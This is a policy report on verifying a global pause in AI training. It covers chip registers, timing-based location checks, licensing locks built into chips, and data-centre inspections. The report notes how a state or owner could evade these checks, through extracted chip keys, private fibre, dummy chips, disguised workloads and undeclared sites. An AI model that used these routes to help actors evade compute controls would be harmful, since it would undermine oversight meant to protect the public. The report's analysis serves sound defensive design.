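The 7 million Nvidia chips in Huang's figures were part of a larger world stock. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI's data in January 2026 showed world capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the stock would have passed 30 million H100-equivalents by November 2026.

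*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives a figure of about 20 million AI chips, also from Epoch AI, but doesn't specify whether these are physical chips or equivalents. If they are physical chips, the figures are reasonably consistent, since the average chip in service is probably more powerful than an H100. A fair working estimate is 20 million chips with the combined power of about 30 million H100s, though either number could easily be wrong by a third.

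A register that records only new sales would miss all of this stock on its first day, but its coverage would improve as buyers added new chips. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, the older chips will make up 38% (1/2.6) of all compute after one year. The table also shows what happens if officials trace four fifths of the older compute, a proportion chosen only for illustration.

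| Time since the register opened | Compute missed, new sales only | Compute missed, 80% of older stock traced |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 100% | 20% |
| 1 year | 38% | 8% |
| 2 years | 15% | 3% |
| 3 years | 6% | 1% |

The share of computing power that a register of new sales misses depends heavily on the growth rate. If the stock only doubled each year, the register would still miss 25% after two years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the rate of 2.6 is not a one-year oddity. It is slower than the tenfold growth in two years that Barnett and colleagues cited in 2025, since 2.6 times a year comes to a little under sevenfold over two years. The calculation leaves out scrapping, which would reduce the missing share. The share is also measured in computing power, and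 would be higher by number of chips because each new chip does more work.

The falling percentages make the register look better than it is. If a fifth of 30 million H100-equivalents are untraced, those 6 million are enough for 120 clusters at the 10^20 threshold. After three years they would be only about 1% of the world's compute, but a government that wanted to cheat would still have any that hadn't worn out. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, so without further tracing an early gap in the register closes slowly.

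To find the older chips, officials would start with the makers' past invoices. Each buyer would declare which chips it still holds, which it sold and to whom, and officials would then ask the next owner the same questions. Avellar and Grunewald do not think anyone could fully trace every chip, particularly those sold through resellers in several countries. It makes sense to trace the largest orders first, because those chips are the most likely to have ended up in clusters that a pause would cover. A government that opened its register a year later would have to account for nearly 80 million H100-equivalents of older chips instead of 30 million.

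### Recording transfers and scrapping

An accurate register goes out of date as soon as owners start selling and replacing chips. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip, unless they know the reseller intends to divert it. So nobody has a clear duty to report where a chip goes after its second or third sale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. One workable rule would keep the seller responsible until the buyer confirms delivery and the chip has responded to a location check from its new site.

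Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, whose staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, owners of 20 million chips would replace about 90,000 a year, not counting those retired because of age. If owners only had to tick a box to report a chip as scrapped, they could hide a working one. The register should therefore require evidence, such as the maker's receipt for the returned part.

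### Reconciling the register with the chips

Officials can first check whether records account for every chip produced. Suppose a maker has produced 1,000,000 chips, of which 50,000 are in its warehouses, 900,000 are held by registered owners and 20,000 have been scrapped. The other 30,000 are unaccounted for. Clerical errors or chips in transit may explain most of the gap, but officials have to investigate to find out.

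Records that balance can still be false, so officials also need to check a random sample of entries against the real chips. If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the register lists 1 million chips or 20 million. If only 0.1% are false, the same confidence takes a sample of about 3,000. A sample of that size could therefore detect 20,000 false entries in a register of 20 million, which is fewer chips than one threshold cluster of H100s.

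Avellar and Grunewald suggest drawing serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or commercial office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Officials would check each chip's identity and return it, and failure to deliver a chip would prompt a visit.

Checks have to examine the chip itself, because labels are easy to fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left.

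### Timing a chip's reply

A remote check can run every day, while sampling finds false entries only occasionally. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number for each check, so that the owner can't record an old reply and play it back from somewhere else. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature against the register and records how long the reply took.

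Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the whole exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore no more than 1,000 km from the landmark. Each extra millisecond, including any the chip spends producing its signature, adds 100 km to the limit.

Suppose the register places a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore, and the landmark receives the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. This rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. The chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur, in Singapore or on much of Sumatra. Landmarks in other cities would each give another circle of possible locations, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates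 for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this method to rule out a claimed location that falls outside the overlap. Real signals often take indirect routes, which makes the circles larger than they need to be.

The 1,000 km limit in the example assumes that the signal travels through fibre. A microwave link can carry a signal at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km. That still excludes mainland China. A verifier who needs proof should use the vacuum speed, because no signal can travel faster.

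*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes using each landmark's past delays to estimate the region where a chip is most likely to be. This gives a smaller area than the physical limit does, but it is easier to fool because it assumes an ordinary connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an evader could use private fibre to answer faster than usual, making a chip seem closer than it is. Estimates from past delays are useful for deciding which chips to investigate, but an accusation against another government should be based on the physical limit.

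AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is easier to fake and that its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

### What a quick reply leaves open

Only a quick reply helps locate a chip. If the reply is slow, the chip may be far away or on a poor connection, or its owner may be deliberately delaying the reply. The rules therefore have to make owners responsible for quick replies, for example by treating repeated slow replies from a registered site as a reason to visit it.

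The signature proves that somebody used the chip's secret key, so an owner who extracted the key could put it in a small device near the landmark and move the chip elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) instead proposes identifying each chip by small hardware differences. This method recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

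The landmarks are a weak point too, since anyone who controls one can report false times. CSET proposes an independent operator certified by BIS, which may satisfy an American regulator but would hardly satisfy China. Two rivals would probably need to run landmarks jointly or place servers in each other's territory. Servers inside the territory are harder to avoid in a large country, because a landmark outside the border cannot precisely locate a chip in the interior. A landmark inside the data centre could confirm that a chip is within a kilometre if the chip replies within 10 millionths of a second.

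A chip also has to be running and connected to respond, so the method reveals little about chips in a crate or warehouse. American authorities have filled part of that gap by hiding physical trackers in high-risk shipments, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports. A cluster that its owner has deliberately disconnected is a more serious problem for a pause, because it could keep training without responding to checks. If a large site stopped responding for a long time, that would require the same action as a failed check.

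Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location doesn't show how it is used, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is right, and it matters more for a pause than for export controls. A chip can be where the register places it and still be training a forbidden model, so a pause also needs some way to check what the chip is being used for.

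### Comparing the methods

Owners could instead submit inventories or signed statements of where their chips are. These would be cheap to collect but would depend on the owners' honesty. The American bill would accept company declarations, site inspections or signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest of these to evade, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. CSET judged signal checks, backed by physical inspections, to be more robust than inventory tools, video inspections or chips sent in by post. Avellar and Grunewald have a more favourable view of sending in randomly selected chips, which they rate as highly effective. The two views are compatible if officials time signal replies from all chips and require only a small random sample to be sent in.

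Governments could also require owners to keep all large groups of AI chips in a small number of declared data centres. One landmark in each building would then be enough to check the chips' locations, and a registered chip that responded from anywhere else would be an obvious breach. Consolidation would make undeclared clusters easier to recognise as violations, though governments would still have to find them. Owners would have to move equipment, and some customers would lose nearby servers. In a war, an enemy could use a complete list of major AI sites to choose targets.

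Barnett and colleagues graded the readiness of these methods in 2025. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The 2026 grades in the table are this report's own.

| Method | What it can establish | 2025 grade | 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through makers and distributors | Who first bought a chip and where it went | High | High, but weak against forged papers |
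| Hardware-enabled location tracking | That a chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Low | Medium on recent Nvidia chips, low for tamper-resistant designs |
| Consolidation in declared data centres | Which sites ought to hold the chips | Medium | Medium |

The low grade for hardware-enabled tracking was arguably harsh even in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, rated signal timing highly feasible within two to four years, though with low precision. Developers had already built a rudimentary version for the H100. *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (TRT World, December 2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version, an optional software update that would appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could start using signal timing in about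 a year.

Coverage is still small. By November 2026 Nvidia's tracking tool covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million chips the company had shipped outside China a year earlier, and a smaller share of its total since then. A pause between rivals also needs protection against key theft and a landmark network that both governments trust. Existing tools provide neither, so the evidence supports a medium grade at most.

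### How the gaps show

Older chips leave the largest gap in coverage. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, puts Blackwell's share of peak compute at about 50% in mid-2026. A feature limited to Blackwell would miss the other half, which is in older Nvidia chips and other makers' products. The H100 prototype suggests that a software update could extend the feature to some of them. The register would show the remaining chips as never having responded to a location check, and officials could sort them by owner and site.

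Smuggling tends to leave oddities in trade records. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises work by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that studied trade records from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found chips travelling from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing facilities made the shipments plausible, and some then going on to Hong Kong. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round numbers. Each oddity has innocent explanations, so officials would look for several in the same chain of sales.

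Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, cites an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips diverted to China in 2024. Nvidia puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have caught, so Nvidia's figure is probably too low. But a small share of Nvidia's sales could be a large share of China's computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide at least around a third of it. For a pause, the absolute number matters most. If the 140,000 chips were all as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for nearly three clusters at the threshold.

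Shell companies cause the register to list the wrong owner for a chip. They were the largest of the three smuggling routes C4ADS identified, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials may notice an order that is too big for the buyer's business, or an owner who never replies to a return request. Checking customers before a sale helps, but it cannot reveal what the owner does with the chips later.

Undeclared sites are harder to find because the register has no entry to check. Lava's search suggests one way to find them. The exposed monitoring software gave unique device identifiers for the processors it found, including 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips. With a complete register, officials could have looked up who was supposed to own each one. Lava cautioned that a Chinese network address does not prove that a machine is in China, since its owner could be routing traffic through another country.

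Nuclear inspections offer a discouraging precedent. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider all the information it had about a state, not just the facilities the state had declared.

A government that makes its own chips could leave some out of the register from the start, and a rival would have no foreign invoices to check it against. The rival would instead have to compare the register with the output of the chip factories. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of inspections at those factories as medium. Until inspectors are allowed in, outsiders can check a Chinese register only against rough estimates, and Epoch AI takes its Huawei figures from third-party analysts.

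## Fitting chips with licensing locks

A licensing lock can stop an AI chip from working, whereas a register and location checks only show where it is. The chip needs a digital licence that somebody outside the data centre has to keep renewing, so a government can stop a cluster by declining to renew the licences, even if its inspectors never reach the site. Locks take longer to put in place than any other part of halt infrastructure, mainly because the strongest designs need new chips.

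### The licence cycle

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A security module on each data-centre chip would check that the chip had a current licence and that its firmware (the low-level code that runs it) was genuine and up to date. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

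Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the cycle in more detail:

1. When the chip powers on, its work allowance is zero and it can do nothing useful.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing body, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The licensing body signs a licence for that number with a private key that it keeps to itself.
4. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the factory has built into its circuits.
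5. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the chip stops until it receives another licence.

As in a location check, the random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence or copying it to another chip. The key in the chip can check signatures but can't produce them. Petrie starts the allowance at zero because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline or in an unknown place. A chip that needs regular permission stops on its own when the permission runs out.

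Petrie would put thousands of copies of this circuit in every chip, each controlling a small but necessary part of the chip's work. Ten thousand copies would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

A licence could expire on a fixed date or after a set number of operations. A fixed date is easier to administer, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot change. A limit on operations needs no clock. An H100 at full speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in 90 days, so the licensing body could allow that many operations for a 90-day licence. If the chip ran at half speed, the licence would last 180 days. A government that refused to renew would know how much more computing the chip could do, but not when it would stop.

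### Stopping a chip or limiting a cluster

The CNAS and Petrie proposals would stop an unlicensed chip from working at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware controls, summarises two less drastic mechanisms that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described in 2024. Under one of these, Offline Licensing, a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

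Limiting chips to 1% of their normal speed would restrict most sites almost as much as shutting the chips off. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would need about 116 days to reach the 10^25 training threshold, instead of a little over a day. But a site with the computing power of a million H100s would still reach it in six days, so the largest sites would need a lock that stops the chips completely.

RAND's other mechanism, Fixed Set, would let chips exchange data quickly only within an approved group. Training a large model normally requires constant data exchange among thousands of chips, so the limit would obstruct large training runs while leaving each chip able to do smaller jobs. This suits a pause that allows ordinary AI use. But Ansari rates such limits inside the chip as speculative, and reports that start-ups have already trained models across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those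 models had up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Fixed Set would probably still hinder a frontier training run today, but it could be much less useful by the time chips with the feature exist.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would be the most selective option. A sealed, tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a guarantee processor, which would monitor the chip's work and could enforce rules about it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that might need a licence only for computations above some threshold. The guarantee processor would also have to install an approved update regularly, for example every three months, or it would block the chip. The approving parties could shorten that interval in a crisis.

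This comes closest to what a pause needs, since existing services could continue without any licence. It is also the hardest to build, because the second processor has to work out what thousands of chips are doing together, while a simple lock only has to check a signature.

### What a chip does without an answer

A chip may request a licence and get no reply because a cable has broken or the licensing body's computers are down. A chip that *fails open* keeps working, which protects its owner from outages they didn't cause, but anybody could then ignore a pause by staying offline. A chip that *fails closed* stops working, so the pause holds, but a fault at the licensing body could shut down AI services that nobody meant to restrict.

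Chips in Petrie's design stop working without a valid licence, and a power cut would erase any allowance they had left. A large site would then need tens of thousands of new licences before it could restart. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs, and emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or carrying the data by hand. If the licensing body permanently lost its signing keys, every chip that depended on them would stop for good, so the body would need to keep backups of the keys in several places.

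*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that would fall back on a baseline set of rules if states could not agree on new ones. For a pause, the baseline could permit running existing models and forbid large training runs. A diplomatic quarrel or technical fault would then leave the pause in force without cutting off ordinary users. If engineers can build it, this is a better default than either disabling the chips or lifting all limits on them.

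### Who issues the licences

Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules in a FlexHEG. If a government uses the lock only on its own companies, the obvious choice is a domestic regulator. Two rivals would each object to the other holding an off-switch for their chips, so they would probably need a system that requires both to sign. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc built the licence mechanism, it could plant flaws that let it restrict the other's chips. They expect that an international body would eventually have to agree on a design, oversee production, and keep a registry of factories, chips and data centres.

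The licensing body also depends on the chip register, because it can't tell which licences to refuse unless it can match each chip to an owner and a site.

What a lock tells a rival also depends on whose chips carry it. CNAS suggested starting with chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. A lock on those chips alone, like a register that left out American data centres, would give Beijing no reason to think that Washington was preparing to pause. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that chips needing licences would build confidence in mutual compliance, but they can do so only if both sides' own chips need licences.

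### How quickly a refusal takes effect

Suppose every locked chip has a 90-day licence and owners renew evenly through the year, so that one ninetieth of the licences expire each day. If the licensing body stops renewing on 1 January, a third of the chips will have stopped after 30 days, two thirds after 60, and all after 90.

Shorter licences let a pause take effect sooner but make everyone more dependent on the licensing body. The table assumes 20 million locked chips whose owners renew on the last possible day.

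| Licence length | Chips stopped 30 days after a refusal | Renewals per day | Chips stopped by a 3-day fault at the licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 100% | 2.9 million | 43% |
| 30 days | 100% | 670,000 | 10% |
| 90 days | 33% | 220,000 | 3% |
| 365 days | 8% | 55,000 | Under 1% |

Owners could protect themselves against faults by renewing early. If they renewed 90-day licences after 80 days, a fault lasting up to ten days would stop no chips. But if renewals were refused, only a quarter of the chips would stop within 30 days.

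Ninety-day licences are far too long for the largest clusters. The chips in a cluster of 50,000 H100s would have an average of 45 days left when renewal was refused, enough for about 39 times the 10^25 threshold. Licences would have to last no more than about 2.3 days to keep the remaining computation below the threshold. Petrie's calculations assume two licences a day, which would be frequent enough. Threshold clusters should probably get licences of a day or two, and everybody else 90 days.

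The delay shrinks if governments set the starting date in advance. Every licence issued after the agreement could end on that date. With 90 days' notice, no existing 90-day licence would run past it, and with 60 days' notice a third of them would. Short licences matter most in an emergency, when there is no notice.

### What exists so far

Licensing locks were barely past the design stage in 2026. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues had rated the readiness of hardware-enabled controls on chip use as low. Ansari's April 2026 review put hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Where sources disagreed, the review used the more cautious rating. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the CNAS licence as a proposal.

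Many of the parts for a licensing lock already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and can prove to an outsider which software it is running. It also has counters that record how many operations it performs, and RAND suggested that extra logic could cap that number at a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest route and the weakest, since Nvidia built the counters to find faults rather than to enforce rules.

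Companies also sell products that work on similar principles. Intel On Demand, which RAND compared to Offline Licensing, lets Intel control which features of a processor a customer can use. CNAS (2024) later pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks that permits only legitimate firmware and operating systems.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that FlexHEGs have one prototype. The prototype takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use, which may help identify the kind of work the chip is doing, but it does not lock anything. Al Ramiah and colleagues call FlexHEGs conceptual and recommend pursuing Offline Licensing and Fixed Set in parallel.

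Experts disagree about how far these parts are from a working lock. The FlexHEG researchers are confident that some variant of their design is feasible, while Sastry and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Much of the disagreement is about which attacker the lock must withstand. CNAS points out that commercial security features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. In a pause, that attacker could be a government that has signed the agreement and owns the data centre. A lock good enough to keep honest companies within the rules is probably close, but one that would reassure Beijing about chips held by the American government, or Washington about chips held by the Chinese government, is much further off.

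A lock can also harm the people who comply. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the added circuits could block legitimate use. Each licence request would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry operators who keep their data centres offline for secrecy. Users would also need to know that the lock had no hidden functions. The FlexHEG researchers want an open design that outsiders can audit, and Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

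### Why locks take longest

Chipmakers first have to change their designs, and Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the new hardware to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when chipmakers start work. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for development alone, and Ansari adds four years for the locks to become sufficiently widespread. Petrie and Aarne's estimate is not independent of CNAS's, because Onni Aarne worked on both.

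Petrie and Aarne's range would run from late 2030 to late 2034 if chipmakers started in January 2027. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Even the fastest case spans an American presidential election, so one government may order the locks and another may decide whether to use them.

The share of computing power with locks depends on how quickly the total grows. The first column of results in the table assumes that the total grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, as in the register calculations, and that every new chip has a lock from the first day. The second keeps that growth rate but assumes that locks cover 25% of new computing power in the first year, 75% in the second and all of it from the third. The last assumes slower growth, with the total doubling each year, and that every new chip has a lock. None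 of the columns accounts for chips being scrapped.

| Time since locked chips went on sale | All new chips locked | Locks phased in | All new chips locked, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62% | 15% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 52% | 75% |
| 3 years | 94% | 82% | 88% |

The phased case is the most realistic of the three, because different makers would finish their designs at different times. After two years, only 52% of computing power would have locks. If the licensing body then refused to renew 90-day licences, about 17% of all computing power would stop within 30 days.

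The longer governments wait to require locks, the more chips will lack them. If locked chips went on sale in 18 months, CNAS's fastest estimate, the stock of unlocked chips would have grown from roughly 30 million H100-equivalents to about 125 million by then, and each further six months of delay would add about 60%. This growth is the best argument for requiring locks before anybody has agreed to a pause. CNAS notes that governments need not use the mechanisms as soon as chips have them. A regulator could renew every licence automatically for years, so the lock would change nothing for owners until a pause began.

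One shortcut that could bring the date forward is to fit new parts to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne think that a modified network card, which carries data between servers, could do the guarantee processor's job, and that companies other than the chipmaker could make it. This might be the only practical way to cover chips in countries that cannot buy the latest Nvidia models.

The other shortcut is a firmware update that makes existing chips require periodic permission to run. If every new chip had a lock, 62% of computing power would be locked after one year, or 81% if an update could also lock half of today's computing power. The update would need the chipmakers' help, since they sign the firmware, and its locks would resist physical tampering less well than new hardware. CNAS therefore proposes to start with firmware, then make chips *tamper-evident*, so that interference leaves a visible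 trace, and later make them tamper-proof.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for an international agreement, comparing it to the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A tamper-evident lock does not have to withstand every attempt to open it, as long as inspectors visit regularly to check for signs of tampering. Aarne and Petrie add that authorities would have to make sure nobody is stockpiling AI chips without locks in undeclared data centres.

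## Building the capacity to inspect data centres

Inspectors would check locks for tampering and compare the chip register with the actual chips. A government could have inspectors working sooner than any lock. Barnett and colleagues gave periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres their highest grade for readiness, and Ansari rates physical inspection "currently deployable". Seven of the eight sets of proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors.

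Those ratings are fair for entering a building and identifying the hardware inside. In a pause that let ordinary AI use continue, inspectors would also need to find out what the hardware was doing and whether there were undeclared data centres, both of which are much harder.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips at each site match the register, that large clusters are idle or doing permitted work, and that no undeclared site exists. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task similarly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In their scheme, the owners of large clusters first declare what they have and what they use it for, and inspectors then check whether the declarations are true and complete.

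Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false chip counts, 80% of forbidden work at declared sites and 30% of undeclared sites. The state would then build an undeclared site, and inspectors would have a 30% chance of catching it. Better chip counting would not directly raise that chance.

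Inspections can indirectly help limit hidden sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the supply of AI chips is finite, so each chip inspectors account for leaves fewer for a hidden site. This works only if inspectors know how many chips the factories have made.

### Counting chips

An inspector at a declared site would pick racks at random on arrival and have each chip in them sign a fresh number with its built-in key, as in a remote location check. If the owner has moved a tenth of the chips elsewhere and filled the gaps with dummies, a sample of 29 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one dummy. Detecting a 1% shortfall with the same confidence takes a sample of about 300, as in the register checks. In a cluster of 50,000 H100s, 1% is 500 chips, which would need almost four months at full speed to reach the 10^25 training threshold.

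Inspectors need to check the building too. Baker and colleagues borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check that the plans show every room and pipe. A data centre's plans could also leave out a hall. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could record whether anybody removed chips.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

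Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a cluster is idle. An H100 draws 700 watts at full power, so 50,000 of them draw 35 megawatts before cooling, and far less when idle. A meter on the site's power supply would show the difference, provided the inspectors had checked for generators and second cables. If the two sides did not trust even the meter, they could switch the chips off or disconnect them and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because the owner would also lose the income from running existing models.

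To confirm that a busy cluster is doing only permitted work, inspectors could combine several of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe:

1. The owner declares each large job, including its code, its data, the number of chips and how long it ran.
2. Inspectors pick random segments of those jobs and run them again on a small cluster that both sides have secured.
3. They add up the chip-hours that the declared jobs should have taken.
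4. They compare this total with the chip-hours that power meters suggest the site has used.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The owner's records account for 5 million, but power readings suggest that the chips were busy for 6.2 million. The unexplained 1.2 million chip-hours are enough for about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, just short of the training threshold. An owner could try to close the gap by exaggerating how long the permitted jobs took, so inspectors who rerun the samples have to check the speed as well as the result.

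Errors in power readings matter most at the largest sites. If the error is 5% at a site with a million H100s, 50,000 chips could do forbidden work undetected and reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in little more than a day. Baker and colleagues accept that methods of this kind suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. They designed their scheme for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Running 5,000 H100s at full speed for 90 days would perform nearly 8 × 10^25 operations, eight times the threshold. A pause with a limit of 10^25 would therefore require power monitoring to catch smaller workloads than the scheme was designed for. Negotiators could raise the limit, or they could put a sensor on every chip instead of one on each rack, which would mean making and fitting millions of sensors.

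Inspectors could also use a device on the cables to log a random sample of the traffic between chips, then look for anything the declared jobs would not produce. But the devices that capture the most traffic would require changes to the hardware next to the chips, and they are useless if the traffic is encrypted and the owner keeps the key. Owners could disguise their work, too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a user might trick software that sorts permitted jobs from forbidden ones, much as people trick the safety filters on chatbots.

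*Verification for International AI Governance* judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices that sit outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design and deploy, far less time than a lock would. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until there has been substantial research and testing.

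Inspectors could fill part of the gap sooner by interviewing staff, and governments could help by protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large forbidden project would normally involve many people who could reveal it. This safeguard weakens as AI systems take over more of the research, and a government could staff a secret project with a few loyal people.

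### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Satellites can find very large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites their distinctive heat and their electricity use, which at a few hundred thousand chips is similar to a small city's. According to the draft, probably nobody now supplies a large data centre through buried power lines. But a state could hide chips inside a plant that already uses a lot of power, so the draft suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one.

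Small sites are harder to detect from their power use. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts, perhaps double that with servers and cooling, which is no more than an ordinary small factory uses. At full speed they would reach 10^25 operations in 58 days. They would take about eight years to reach 5 × 10^26, roughly the size of the largest training runs in 2025, so a small hidden site cannot repeat those runs in a useful time. Better algorithms would make such a site more dangerous each year.

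Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers, though they could be used to estimate its size. Baker and colleagues therefore class satellite images, and inspections that follow up on them, as supplements to other checks. Neither would work well for an underwater site or for training spread over many small clusters.

Trying to hide a site can expose it in other ways. For example, few companies have built underwater data centres, and any of their employees might report the contract. Suppliers of specialised cooling and electrical equipment could also tell inspectors where they delivered it. For small sites, the register's count of missing chips remains the best defence.

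### Setting up the service

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US government set up a project on verification methods, including on-site inspections, before there is a treaty to verify. The paper as a whole is about a single national project to build artificial general intelligence, with the option of switching to an international agreement that delays it. A rival that saw the verification project would have good reason to wonder whether it was meant to support the national project or an agreement to delay.

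Inspectors would first need a legal right of entry. In the United States this would take more than a statute, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention set out how officials could obtain warrants for international inspections of private chemical plants, and a law on data centres could copy that procedure. It could also include a power to bring in foreign inspectors once an agreement took effect. A government that only wants to catch smugglers has little use for that clause, so a rival could learn more from it than from the rest of the law.

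The number of inspectors needed depends on how often they visit. Suppose 300 sites each need four visits a year, and each visit takes six inspectors three days. That is 21,600 inspector-days a year, compared with the roughly 14,000 that the IAEA's nuclear inspectors spend in the field. If each inspector spent 100 days a year on site, the work would take 216 inspectors, several times the 50 or so people whom IFP counted as working on technical verification worldwide.

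The first full count would take longer than the routine visits. If the world's 20 million AI chips sit eight to a server and each server takes five minutes to check, the count would need about 26,000 working days, or 120 for each of the 216 inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls a physical inspection of every chip an enormous undertaking and rules out repeating it often. It proposes using inspectors for an initial check of each site, follow-ups after repairs or when suspicions arise, and random visits. Starting early would leave fewer chips to count, as with the register.

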